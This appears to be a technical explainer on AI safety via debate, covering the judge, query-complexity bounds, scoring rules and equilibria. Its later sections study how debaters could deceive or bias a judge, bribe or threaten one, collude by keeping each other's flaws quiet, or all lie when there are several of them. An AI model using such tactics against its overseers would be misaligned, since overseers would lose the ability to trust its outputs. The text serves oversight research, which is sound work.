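With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, the judge catches a lie in a single run with probability at least 1/64. The debaters can repeat the protocol with new random choices while Alice's original answer stays fixed. Over 191 runs, the judge catches the lie with probability at least 1 − (63/64)¹⁹¹, or just over 95%. This takes 191 checks, while a complete search of the tree would take 99³ = 970,299 if each claim has 99 parts.

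The saving comes entirely from the low sensitivity. If Alice's argument needed all 99 parts to be true at each level, ρ would have to be 99 and the bound would be 1/970,299. Picking parts at random would then be no better than searching the whole tree.

The designer has to choose the limit. With 99 papers, the majority rule and a limit of 4, Alice can use the split only if at least 66 papers support her claim. A limit of 8 lets her use it with as few as 56, but it lowers the bound for three levels to 1/512, so 95% certainty takes 1,533 runs instead of 191.

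The protocol also depends on the judge's answers at the bottom being right, which Li and colleagues' model makes true by definition. If the judge instead made a mistake in 1% of checks, at random, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 191 runs about 85% of the time. The designer could count her losses instead of rejecting her after the first one. An honest Alice would lose about 1% of runs and a dishonest one at least 2.5%, but telling the two apart reliably would take several times as many runs.

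Step 2 may also be difficult, because the calculation can involve a separate condition for every sensitive block, and 99 sub-claims can have an enormous number of blocks. This isn't a problem for the majority rule, where equal weights on the supporting papers are already the best choice. But for an irregular rule with many inputs, Bob might not be able to find the best weights.

### One strategy for every opponent, or a new one for each

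In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob can use the same method against every Alice, whereas in prover-estimator debate he has to adapt to the Alice he faces.

In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy, and the follower sees it before choosing the best response. In rock-paper-scissors, a follower who has seen the leader's move can always win, but no single move beats every move the leader could make. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove their theorem for this kind of game, with Alice as the leader. Their proof constructs Bob by playing Alice against herself, so Alice's strategy must be fixed first. They recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always learns from debates against a Bob who has adapted to her current strategy.

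A dominant strategy is at least as good as any other, whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues say that honesty is dominant for both debaters in their protocol, and they expect this to make training much more stable. The definition fits an Alice with the right answer and a suitable decomposition, because she wins every run. It fits Bob a little less well, because if he happens to know which paper is flawed, he does better to pick it than to pick at random. The proof instead guarantees him a minimum chance of catching a lie, whatever Alice does.

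The prover-estimator guarantee holds on average over many questions, while Li and colleagues' bound applies to each question separately. Under the prover-estimator guarantee, Alice could be right almost always and still answer the same few questions wrong every time.

### Why no protocol of this type can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that their protocol is close to the best possible. Suppose Bob is honest and works together with the judge, and both can see Alice's entire tree. They may ask *m* questions about human judgement in total, including those that Bob answers from his own knowledge of what people would say. If every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and they want to be wrong with probability at most ε whether the claim is true or false, they need

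*m* ≥ (1 − 2ε) ρ^*d*.

With ρ = 4, *d* = 3 and ε = 5%, this is 57.6, so they need at least 58 questions. The protocol uses 191 in the same situation, about three times as many.

To see why, imagine that they ask their questions about a true claim. Because the tree is so large, there must be some set of claims at the bottom that they rarely ask about, but that would change the overall answer if all the claims in the set had the opposite truth value. Now imagine a second world where human judgement differs on exactly those claims. Bob and the judge will nearly always get the same answers in both worlds, so they can't tell which one they are in. (The proof assumes that all the claims at the bottom are different.)

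This doesn't contradict the fixed number of human judgements in doubly-efficient debate, because the lower bound counts Bob's work as well as the judge's. There, the judge could settle the matter with a single check, but Bob would first have to go through all 970,299 claims to find the false one.

The bound depends on treating human judgement as a black box, meaning that the only way to learn what people would say about a question is to ask them. All the protocols in this section do this. Some of the strongest results in computer science about checking another party's work instead assume that the checker has the full code of the computation. With that code, a single untrusted AI could convince a weak checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, without an opponent. Chen and colleagues point out that this method fails when part of the computation is a person's judgement, because nobody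 has the code for it. This failure is the theoretical reason for having a second debater.

They also show how much it could help to know something about the structure of the answers. If the answers follow a simple enough algebraic formula (a polynomial of low degree), one AI with limited computing power can prove its result to a checker who asks only a single question. They see this as a first step towards cases where a simple machine learning model could predict the answers. Li and colleagues think that nobody is likely to "read the code" of human judgement, but that a weaker assumption about it might be enough to beat their bound. Their protocol doesn't use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, and they wonder whether another protocol could.

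## The judge: checking claims and forming a verdict

In Li and colleagues' protocol, the judge only has to assess one simple claim correctly, because everyone has agreed in advance on a rule that turns that assessment into a verdict. The vacation debate has no such rule, so the judge has to check facts, such as how long the expedited passport service takes, and also decide whether together they favor Bali or Alaska. A judge who gets every fact right can still draw the wrong conclusion.

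### Why the judge isn't a third player

Kovařík and Carey represent the judge by a parameter, *J*. Changing *J* can change which answers and arguments are legal, when the debate ends, which check follows it, and what utilities the debaters receive. For example, one judge may accept a rephrased argument that another rules out as a repeat. *J* does not affect the possible worlds, the checks that exist, or the language the debaters use.

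A player chooses a strategy to achieve its goals. If the judge were a player in this sense, the game would no longer be a two-player zero-sum game, and it might not have a single value. If the judge's behaviour is fixed, the debaters can predict the verdict and reason backwards from it, even when the judge asks questions. Kovařík and Carey suggest adding a judge who asks questions as a "chance" player, whose moves follow fixed probabilities like the roll of a die.

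### What a check tells the judge

Kovařík and Carey define an experiment as a function *e* that takes the actual world *w* and returns *e*(*w*), the set of worlds the judge still considers possible after seeing the result. In the earlier example, getting to Bali requires both an expedited appointment and a seat on the plane. The four possible worlds have probabilities 0.56, 0.14, 0.24 and 0.06, and the answer is yes only in the first. If the judge phones the airline and learns that there is a seat, the judge rules out the worlds with probabilities 0.14 and 0.06, and the probability of yes rises from 0.56 to 0.56/0.80 = 0.70.

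In feature debate, each experiment reveals one elementary fact. More generally, an experiment is a low-effort and possibly unreliable way to get information, such as comparing two restaurants' menus instead of eating at both. It may also be dangerous, for example if the judge runs a program a debater supplied. Kovařík and Carey account for this danger by including experiments that can bypass the debate and directly set the utilities and the debate error.

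For human judges, a checkable fact is one they can look up or recognise as true when they see it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) suggests that debaters arguing about physics could quote a sentence or paragraph from Wikipedia.

Judges may also have to check a logical step without understanding the words in it. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice has said exactly where the first mistake is. Both debaters accept that a certain "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of functors can still see that she is wrong. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, since a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical.

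### How an unused check can deter lies

The judge in feature debate can check only one fact, although each side may state many. To see why one check can be enough, suppose that Alice gets −0.4 if she tells the truth, +0.6 if she tells a lie that the judge believes, and −1 if the judge catches her lying. If Bob recognises every lie and points it out, lying always gets her −1, so she tells the truth. The same applies to Bob. Nobody lies, and the judge never catches anyone. (Debaters in the single-pixel game can describe pixels they never reveal for the same reason.)

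This requires Bob to know that Alice's claim is false. If he knows this with probability *p*, her average utility from lying is

0.6 × (1 − *p*) − 1 × *p* = 0.6 − 1.6*p*.

This is more than −0.4 whenever *p* is below 0.625. So if Bob would recognise only half of her lies, Alice should lie. Bob could easily miss that many if the debaters see different parts of the world. He also needs a turn to object.

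The judge must be able to test the claim, which is impossible in a debate about a coin that nobody reveals. The penalty for lying must also leave a debater worse off than honesty would. Utilities can't go below −1, so a debater who would get −1 by being honest can't be made worse off for lying. The rules should also discourage false accusations, because Bob could otherwise make the judge spend its only check on one of Alice's true claims and then lie himself.

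### The verdict as an average

The judge in feature debate knows the prior π, which gives the probability of each world, and updates it correctly on every fact the debaters reveal. If they have revealed the facts numbered *i*₁, ..., *i*_k, the verdict is

*f̂* = E_π[*f* | the revealed values of facts *i*₁, ..., *i*_k].

This is the posterior mean: the average of *f* over all the worlds that fit the revealed facts, weighted by their probabilities.

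Suppose *f* is the share of a hotel's last three guests who liked it, and each guest had a 50% chance of liking it, independently of the others. All three liked it, so *f* = 1. Each debater may reveal one fact. Alice, who argues for a high answer, reveals that the first guest liked the hotel. Bob, who argues for a low one, reveals that there is a piano in the lobby. The judge's verdict is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.67.

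But Bob was looking for something bad to say about the hotel. If either of the other guests had disliked it, he would have mentioned that instead of the piano. A judge who took this into account would conclude that all three guests liked the hotel and give the correct verdict of 1.

The same oversight helped Alice before Bob spoke. The three guests' opinions can combine in eight equally likely ways, and in seven of them she could have mentioned a satisfied guest. The average share of satisfied guests in those seven cases is 4/7, or about 0.57, but the judge put it at 0.67.

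Kovařík and Carey acknowledge in a footnote that their judge ignores how debaters strategically select evidence, which keeps the verdict a fixed formula. A judge who interprets Bob's choice of the piano has to know what Bob would have said in other worlds, and that depends on how Bob expects the judge to interpret him. Such a judge is harder to treat as a fixed part of the game. The inference also requires Bob to be good at debating, since a weak debater might have overlooked a complaint.

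In realistic debates, the evidence may also be correlated, as when one guest copies another's review. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that debate may not work for AI research tasks that are hard to supervise, because it has no good way to aggregate correlated evidence. Irving and colleagues propose that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the pieces of evidence can simply be added together, but Irving and colleagues aren't sure it works in general.

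### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* measures the judge's work in bits (0s or 1s). A question's debate query complexity is the fewest bits the judge must read, from the input and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict whatever the dishonest side does.

Consider the hallway lamp again, where flipping any switch changes the lamp. If there are 1,024 switches, a judge working alone has to look at all of them to know whether the lamp is on. With two debaters, it goes like this:

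1. Alice writes down 1,023 intermediate results. Each combines two entries, which can be switches or earlier results, and the last one is her answer.
2. Bob names a result that doesn't follow from its two entries. It takes 10 bits to name one of 1,023 results.
3. The judge reads those 10 bits, the disputed result, and the two entries it combines.

That makes 13 bits. If Alice's answer is false, at least one of her steps is wrong, and Bob can name it. In general, if the calculation has *s* steps of this kind, the judge has to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits.

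The judge can't do much better than this. The first bit the judge reads is always in the same position. The second can be in two positions, depending on the value of the first, and the third can be in any of four. With ten reads, the judge could look at no more than 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 positions. At least one of the 1,024 switches would then never affect the verdict, although it does affect the lamp, so the judge has to read at least 11 bits. Choosing what to read at random doesn't help much. Even if such a judge may be wrong a third of the time, it needs at least log₂ *n* − 3 reads when the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, which is 7 reads for the lamp.

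Debaters can also take over the judge's reasoning. If reaching a verdict would take a long calculation, Alice writes that out too, and Bob points to a mistake in it. The judge then checks only that step instead of weighing the whole debate. This is how the paper proves that, for every problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the input's length. The converse also holds, with a technical adjustment that gives the judge some fixed advice for each input length.

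In the paper's example, the judge would need only about 20 reads for an input of a million bits. That is roughly the minimum for a question that depends on every bit. If the judge's calculation has a trillion steps, the upper bound is still only 43 reads.

These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never misreads anything. The transcript can also be extremely long, though the judge skips most of it. Each step in the lamp example is a mechanical operation on two bits, whereas a person judging an argument about vacations has to interpret sentences. The paper leaves open how many times the judge must read from the transcript when some steps require human value judgments.

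### Three models of the judge

Theoretical work on debate has modelled the judge in different ways.

| Model of the judge | What the debaters know about the judge | What the theory measures |
|---|---|---|
| A polynomial-time program | The whole program | Which questions a debate can settle |
| A black-box oracle | The answers to the questions they have asked | How many questions about human judgment the protocol needs |
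| An unknown verifier | A set of possible verifiers, and past verdicts | How many wrong answers the debaters give while learning |

Irving and colleagues use a program as the judge, so the debaters can calculate in advance how it will react to any argument. Li and colleagues instead treat human judgment as a black box, or oracle, that returns 1 or 0 for any claim.

People don't always give the same answer, so *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* lets the oracle return a probability distribution over answers. Asking enough times reveals the most common answer despite random noise. But if most people make the same mistake, asking more of them only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

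*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, a paper from November 2026, questions the assumption that AI's advantage over people is mainly computing power. Even a very advanced AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. When an AI seems to solve such a problem, as AlphaFold does in predicting protein shapes, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. On this view, the judge mainly lacks facts that the AI has learned.

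In the paper's model, however, the debaters do the learning. They don't know how the judge reaches verdicts. If they did, they could work out the true answers. In each round they get a new question, propose an answer, argue about it, and hear the verdict, but nobody tells them the true answer.

One of the paper's examples shows how much damage wrong verdicts can do. In it, the right answer is the same for every question, either always yes or always no. Each question allows four possible pairs of arguments, one of which misleads the judge. The misleading pair varies from question to question, and the debaters don't know which it is. If they choose their arguments at random, three quarters of the verdicts are right, so they soon discover the answer. With a good strategy, they make fewer than nine mistakes in total on average, however long they continue.

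Now suppose that in a random third of the rounds the judge gives the wrong verdict regardless of the arguments. A verdict is then right with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, so the debaters learn nothing from it. Over 300 rounds, the 100 bad rounds lead to about 150 wrong answers.

For some sets of possible judges, debaters who would make at most *d* mistakes with a reliable judge make on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes if *k* of the judge's verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label giving the supposedly correct answer after each round, *k* wrong labels add only slightly more than *k* mistakes in the long run. Both results hold even though the debaters in this part of the paper cooperate to find the truth.

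### How judges go wrong

A judge can start with the wrong prior. Suppose the evidence in a debate is eight times as likely if a hotel is good as if it is bad. A judge who correctly starts with even odds ends up 89% confident that the hotel is good. A judge who starts with odds of 16 to 1 against it reasons just as correctly but ends up at 2 to 1 against, or 33% confident. More evidence might still persuade this judge, but the debate may end first. Kovařík and Carey warn that a biased judge could make failures normal that would require unusual worlds with an unbiased judge.

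Real judges may also evaluate evidence differently depending on what they already believe. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, about half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The share of human judges who chose the correct statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. It didn't rise when a single AI adviser argued for one answer (51.3% before, 48.8% after). So debate can correct false beliefs, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers asked about a related subtopic instead, the improvement was smaller and not statistically significant.

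Weaker AI judges had mixed results. Without instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

Style can also influence a verdict. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story. In most of the debates, one side's speeches were rewritten to be longer, to use more jargon, to contain logical fallacies, or to anchor the judge on information presented early. These changes shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, taken across cases where that side was right and cases where it was wrong. The results were too uncertain to establish the effect of each technique on its own.

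The experiment may overstate the danger in one respect, because the other side's speeches stayed the same. Debate is supposed to let opponents point out fallacies, but here they could not. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and had pushed none the other way. But debaters trained to win would also search for effective techniques, probably much more thoroughly.

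Sometimes a judge misunderstands the question. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an informal debate about theoretical computer science in which the judge believed the liar for this reason. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the misunderstanding. In the next debate, the organisers let a judge ask questions throughout.

A debater might also manipulate the judge through bribes or threats. Kovařík and Carey point out that the debater only needs the judge to believe it can carry these out. Irving and colleagues think a single short sentence is unlikely to take control of someone's mind. They therefore suggest keeping statements short, so that the other debater can expose an attempt before it succeeds. Short statements are little help if the first successful attempt lets a misaligned system escape human control.

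### Better judges and juries

According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the ideal judge has neutral priors and doesn't know which side the untrusted model favours. The designer can fairly easily hide the model's original answer so that it doesn't bias the judge, but judges with neutral priors on a controversial question are much harder to find.

Irving and colleagues suggest choosing better judges, training them, and giving them better instructions. They cite evidence that cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predict how prone people are to belief bias, and that people do better on science tests when the instructions ask about knowledge instead of belief. If people judge some kinds of questions badly, it may be enough to know which kinds and avoid relying on debate for them. Kovařík and Carey mention giving judges an exam to see whether a debate improved their understanding or only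 changed their minds.

Irving and colleagues also suggest a majority vote among judges. If 101 judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. A vote therefore reduces the effect of random errors but makes the verdict more likely to reflect a widespread misconception.

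Errors are often far from independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) studied language models that grade other models' answers. When all the votes came from the same Qwen3 model, the correlation between their errors was 0.94 to 0.97 on one benchmark. A correlation of 1 would mean that they always err together, so a hundred votes would be no more accurate than one. Combining models from different families didn't make the errors independent either.

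Voting may help human judges more than AI judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of human judges from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result of any group method. No method significantly improved the accuracy of groups of AI judges. Discussion could favour the wrong answer. In panels of similar judges, minorities with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than minorities with the wrong answer switched to the right one. The reverse was true in diverse panels.

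### Is there a threshold of judging skill?

Irving and colleagues argue that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve. They base this on their PSPACE theorem, in which a fairly simple program is a good enough judge for debaters far more capable than it is. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes what might happen below that level. A judge who is biased but willing to reconsider could reach unbiased verdicts with the help of an honest debater. But a judge who welcomes any argument that confirms a bias would reward debaters for supplying more such arguments, and debate would then amplify the judge's weaknesses rather than strengths.

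Majority voting has an exact threshold of this kind at 50%, but nobody knows where the threshold for debate is, or whether people are above it. The theorem shows that a suitable program exists for each problem in PSPACE, not that human judging ability can be ranked on a single scale with a cut-off. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* itself calls the threshold model "only intuition". Debate may work only some of the time for a wide range of judges, and the threshold may vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

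How much skill the judge needs also seems to depend on the protocol. In a 2026 experiment with mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues weakened the AI judge and compared debates with and without a final rebuttal from Alice. The rebuttal helped the weakened judge more than the standard one. With it, the weakened judge's debates led to nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge's debates without it, so an extra turn can make up for some lack of skill. But the weakened judge's verdicts were less reliable from the start, and they deteriorated at a similar rate to the standard judge's as training went on.

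To test whether a judge is good enough, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't. But debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows, so *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* asks whether people who judge well in one field also judge well in others. The ability to evaluate an argument might carry over between fields even though knowledge often doesn't.

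## Utilities: how the verdict becomes a zero-sum game

The debaters' incentives depend on the rule that turns the verdict into a reward. In feature debate, the verdict *v* is a number between 0 and 1, the judge's average of *f* over the worlds that fit the revealed facts. If Alice (player 1) answered *a*₁ and Bob answered *a*₂, Kovařík and Carey set their utilities to

*u*₁ = |*v* − *a*₂| − |*v* − *a*₁| and *u*₂ = −*u*₁.

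Alice's utility is the distance between Bob's answer and the verdict minus the distance between her own answer and the verdict. If the verdict is 0.7, Alice answered 0.6 and Bob answered 0.3, she gets 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.3 and he gets −0.3. The true answer doesn't appear in the formula, so it can affect the utilities only through the verdict.

### Margins or wins

A simpler rule gives +1 to the debater whose answer is closer to the verdict and −1 to the other. Both rules pick the same winner for a given verdict, but they give the debaters different incentives.

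Suppose the only answers are yes (1) and no (0), and Alice answers yes. Her utility under the first rule is *v* − (1 − *v*) = 2*v* − 1, which is +0.5 if the judge ends up 75% sure of yes and +0.02 if the judge is 51% sure. Under win-or-lose scoring she gets +1 in both cases, so she has no reason to raise the verdict once it is safely above 50%, and Bob has no reason to lower it if he can't get it below 50%.

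The difference disappears on average if the judge picks a winner at random, choosing yes with probability *v*. Alice's expected score is then *v* − (1 − *v*) again. But each result is noisier, so training needs more debates to learn the same thing.

Kovařík and Carey also mention dividing a fixed reward in proportion to 1/distance. If Alice's answer is 0.1 from the verdict and Bob's is 0.3 from it, she gets 75% of the reward. She also gets 75% if the distances are 0.01 and 0.03, even though the difference between them has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.02. This rule therefore keeps rewarding precision when both answers are already close to the verdict.

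Sometimes the designer can't choose the utilities. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, consider an uninformed decision-maker who hears two better-informed agents argue for different courses of action. Two vendors who both want a sale, for example, care about the outcome regardless of the scoring rule. The designer can then only choose how the arguments determine the winner.

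### Two switches

Suppose the hallway lamp has two switches and is on if exactly one of them is up. Each switch is up with probability 0.1, independently of the other. Both happen to be up, so the true answer to the question "Is the lamp on?" is 0. Each debater may reveal one fact, either the position of a switch or something irrelevant, such as a fact about the piano in the hotel lobby.

The judge starts with a probability of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 that the lamp is on. After learning that one switch is up, the judge expects the other to be down, so the probability rises to 0.9. After learning about both, the judge knows that the lamp is off. The possible verdicts are:

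| | Second argument: a switch | Second argument: the piano or similar |
|---|---|---|
| First argument: a switch | 0 | 0.9 |
| First argument: the piano or similar | 0.9 | 0.18 |

Once the answers are fixed, the debater with the higher answer wants a high verdict and the other wants a low one. Suppose *a*₁ is above *a*₂. Alice's utility is −(*a*₁ − *a*₂) for any verdict up to *a*₂, rises steadily as the verdict moves from *a*₂ to *a*₁, and stays at *a*₁ − *a*₂ for any higher verdict, so raising the verdict never lowers her utility.

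If the side pushing down argues second, it can answer a revealed switch by revealing the other one, which makes the verdict 0. The side pushing up therefore starts with the piano, the other side also says something irrelevant, and the verdict, called *l*, is 0.18. If the side pushing up argues second, it can get a verdict of 0.9, called *h*, whatever the first argument was. In general *l* is never above *h*, because the second speaker can adapt to what the first one said.

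This solves the arguing game for any two answers. If Alice answers 0 and Bob answers 0.5, Alice argues for a lower verdict. When she argues second, the verdict is 0.18 and she gets 0.32 − 0.18 = +0.14. When she argues first, the verdict is 0.9 and she gets 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5. A random draw decides the order, so her expected utility is (0.14 − 0.5)/2 = −0.18. This is the value of the arguing game for that pair of answers, and it fills one cell of the answering game's payoff matrix.

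### Which answers are optimal

The other cells follow from a general formula. Suppose Alice's answer is the lower one. The verdict is *l* if she argues second and *h* if she argues first, so her expected utility is

½(|*l* − *a*₂| − |*l* − *a*₁|) + ½(|*h* − *a*₂| − |*h* − *a*₁|).

If her answer is the higher one, *l* and *h* change places and the sum stays the same. Now collect the terms for each answer:

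½(|*a*₂ − *l*| + |*a*₂ − *h*|) − ½(|*a*₁ − *l*| + |*a*₁ − *h*|).

For an answer *a* between *l* and *h*, the two distances |*a* − *l*| and |*a* − *h*| add up to exactly *h* − *l*. If *a* is outside the interval, both distances include the gap between *a* and the interval, so the sum is *h* − *l* plus twice that gap. Write dist(*a*, [*l*, *h*]) for the gap, which is 0 inside the interval. The two *h* − *l* terms cancel, which leaves

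expected *u*₁ = dist(*a*₂, [*l*, *h*]) − dist(*a*₁, [*l*, *h*]).

Alice can't affect the first term, so whatever Bob answers, her optimal answers are exactly those in [*l*, *h*], which make the second term 0. Bob's optimal answers are the same.

(The appendix to Kovařík and Carey's paper reaches the same conclusion from a formula that is wrong for answers outside the interval. In the lamp example, it gives Alice an expected loss of 0.09 for answering 0 against 0.5, half the correct amount. When she argues second, the formula subtracts her distance from the interval once, and it should subtract it twice.)

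For the lamp, the interval runs from 0.18 to 0.9. The table shows Alice's expected utility for three of the possible answers.

| | Bob answers 0 | Bob answers 0.5 | Bob answers 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice answers 0 (true) | 0 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Alice answers 0.5 | +0.18 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Alice answers 1 | +0.08 | −0.10 | 0 |

Both debaters know that the lamp is off, but neither should say so, because proving it takes two facts and each debater has only one argument. An opponent who wants a high verdict won't supply the missing fact. If the designer allows only yes and no as answers, the middle row and column disappear and both debaters answer yes.

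Win-or-lose scoring has the same optimal answers here but penalizes mistakes differently. Alice's answer of 0 beats Bob's 0.5 when the verdict is 0.18 and loses when it is 0.9, so her average loss is zero. If Bob answers 0.3 instead, he is closer to both verdicts, and she always loses. Under the first rule, she loses 0.18 on average against either of Bob's answers, so training gets a steadier signal about how bad an answer is.

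### The advantage of arguing second

If both answers are inside the interval, each debater expects 0 before the draw, but whoever argues second then gains |*a*₁ − *a*₂| and the other loses the same amount. Suppose Alice answers 0.2 and Bob answers 0.8. If Alice argues second, the verdict is 0.18 and she gets 0.62 − 0.02 = +0.6. If she argues first, she gets −0.6. The gain can be as much as *h* − *l*, which is 0.72 for the lamp. With switches that are up only 1% of the time, the interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.99, so the gain can reach about 0.97.

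Kovařík and Carey suggest using this as a warning sign. If all answers in an interval are optimal, at least one of them is at least half the interval's width from the truth. So a designer who doesn't know the true answer can repeat a debate in the opposite order, and should distrust the debate if the utilities change much.

A small change doesn't show that the debate works, though. Suppose each switch is up half the time. The judge stays at 50% until both positions are known, so *l* and *h* are both 0.5 and the order makes no difference. Both debaters answer 0.5 even though the lamp is off. Kovařík and Carey also note that framing and anchoring might favour the first speaker in real debates, which could hide an advantage for the second.

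Randomising the order makes the answering game fair. If Bob always argues second, he wants his answer far from Alice's, and she wants hers close to his. At equilibrium, he picks *l* or *h* with equal probability, and she can use any mix of answers from the interval whose average is the midpoint. For the lamp, Bob says 0.18 or 0.9, Alice can always say 0.54, and he gains 0.36 on average.

### Three scoring rules when Alice answers first

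The calculation so far treats both debaters alike. In many versions of debate, Alice answers first and Bob responds, and the designer has to decide whether Bob must defend an answer too. In the digit game, let *J*(*c*) be the probability that the judge gives to digit *c* after seeing all the revealed pixels. Alice commits to a digit *a* before either side reveals anything. Three possible rules are:

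- **Asymmetric:** Bob names no digit. Alice gets *J*(*a*) and Bob gets −*J*(*a*).
- **Symmetric:** Bob sees Alice's digit and immediately commits to a digit *b*, which may be the same. Alice gets *J*(*a*) − *J*(*b*) and Bob gets the negative of that.
- **Commit-last:** The utilities are the same as in the symmetric rule, but Bob names *b* only after the last pixel.

Suppose Alice says the picture shows a 3, and 8 is the most plausible alternative. The table gives her utility for three invented endings.

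| What the pixels suggest | *J*(3) | *J*(8) | Asymmetric | Symmetric, Bob said 8 | Symmetric, Bob said 3 | Commit-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly a 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Hardly anything | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Probably an 8 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |

Under the asymmetric rule, Bob likes the second ending best. He only has to keep the judge unsure, not show that the digit is something else, so criticism is easy and can leave the judge underconfident in a correct answer.

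The symmetric rule makes him defend an alternative. But if Alice's digit is so strong that every alternative would lose, his best choice is to copy it. Her utility is then *J*(3) − *J*(3) = 0, whatever the pixels show. Neither debater has any reason to choose informative pixels, and the judge might as well look at random ones. (The same thing happens in feature debate when *a*₁ = *a*₂.)

This does little harm if the arguments are only meant to deter bad answers. It does more harm if somebody needs the arguments themselves, for example to train the judge. Debaters who always agree would also get little practice at the arguments that are supposed to defeat a false answer.

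A rule forbidding Bob to copy Alice would be hard to apply to long written answers, because it would be hard to tell whether two of them really differ. The commit-last rule avoids this problem. Bob can still agree with Alice in the end, but he can't fix the score at 0 in advance. Alice therefore has to reveal pixels that keep her digit ahead, while Bob looks for pixels that put another digit ahead. The rule still doesn't reward her for a wide lead, as the first two endings show.

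### Collusion

Without zero-sum scoring, debaters can have a reason to collude. Suppose each debater earned the judge's rating of its own answer, and both answers have a flaw. The judge rates an answer at 0.8 if nobody mentions its flaw and at 0.2 if somebody does. If Bob exposes Alice's flaw, she can expose his, and both ratings drop to 0.2, so both do better to keep quiet. Kovařík and Carey describe this incentive as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". They expect it to appear if both agents are rewarded when both answers seem good, or if both are penalized when the debate is inconclusive.

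If each debater's utility is instead its own rating minus its opponent's, both get 0 when both keep quiet (0.8 − 0.8) and when both speak up (0.2 − 0.2). If only one speaks up, it gets +0.6 and the other gets −0.6, so speaking up is now better whatever the opponent does. More generally, no agreement can give both debaters more than the value of the game, because one side's gain is the other's loss, and the losing side could do better by playing optimally on its own.

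This argument covers only rewards from the debate. Two systems that share some other goal, such as getting a flawed piece of research accepted, may both give up reward to achieve it. Zero-sum scoring also doesn't help if a single model plays both sides and training credits it with the sum of the two utilities, because that sum is 0 for every possible debate and the model learns nothing. Training has to credit each debater's statements with that debater's own utility.

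*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* similarly distinguishes an oppositional setting, where each debater optimises its own objective, from one where the two optimise together as a single entity. In the oppositional setting, if both debaters already know how the judge decides and play optimally, the proposer always gives the true answer and supports it with arguments the other debater can't refute.

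Opposed interests don't guarantee that debaters say anything useful, either. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) models a judge who responds optimally to debaters, where sending a message doesn't lower a debater's payoff. It finds what economists call a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the judge decides exactly as well as without a debate. A judge who expects uninformative messages is right to ignore them, and debaters who are ignored have no reason to say anything informative.

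Feature debate avoids this outcome because the debaters can only state true facts and the judge always updates on them. If debaters can lie, the judge needs checks that could expose the lies, even in a zero-sum game.

### More than two debaters

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) shows that adding more debaters can make all of them lie, even though it might seem to make collusion harder. In the paper's model, the debaters commit to answers one after another, and each sees the earlier answers. If they all agree, the judge has to accept their answer. Otherwise they present evidence over many rounds, and the judge picks the answer with the most support. Each piece of evidence adds about the same amount of support to its side's answer. One debater on the winning side, chosen at random, receives a prize of 1. Each debater also has a very slight preference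 about whether the judge is right.

So a debater wants to be on the winning side, but with few others to share the prize. Suppose there are two possible answers and three debaters, Alice, Bob and Carol, who speak in that order and slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. The larger side has more evidence and wins. Working backwards:

1. If Alice and Bob disagree, whichever side Carol joins will win, and her chance of the prize is 1/2 either way. Her slight preference decides, and she picks the false answer.
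2. If Alice has told the truth and Bob agrees, Carol joins them and Bob's chance is 1/3. If he lies, Carol sides with him and his chance is 1/2, so he lies.
3. If Alice has lied, Bob lies too, since Carol would side against him if he told the truth.
4. Alice will therefore be alone and get nothing if she tells the truth. If she lies, all three agree and her chance is 1/3. All three lie.

Without Carol, the same preferences lead both debaters to tell the truth, provided that true answers are slightly easier to support than false ones. If Alice tells the truth and Bob lies, each side has one debater, so the true answer ends up with slightly more support and Bob gets nothing. If Alice lies, Bob tells the truth and wins the whole prize.

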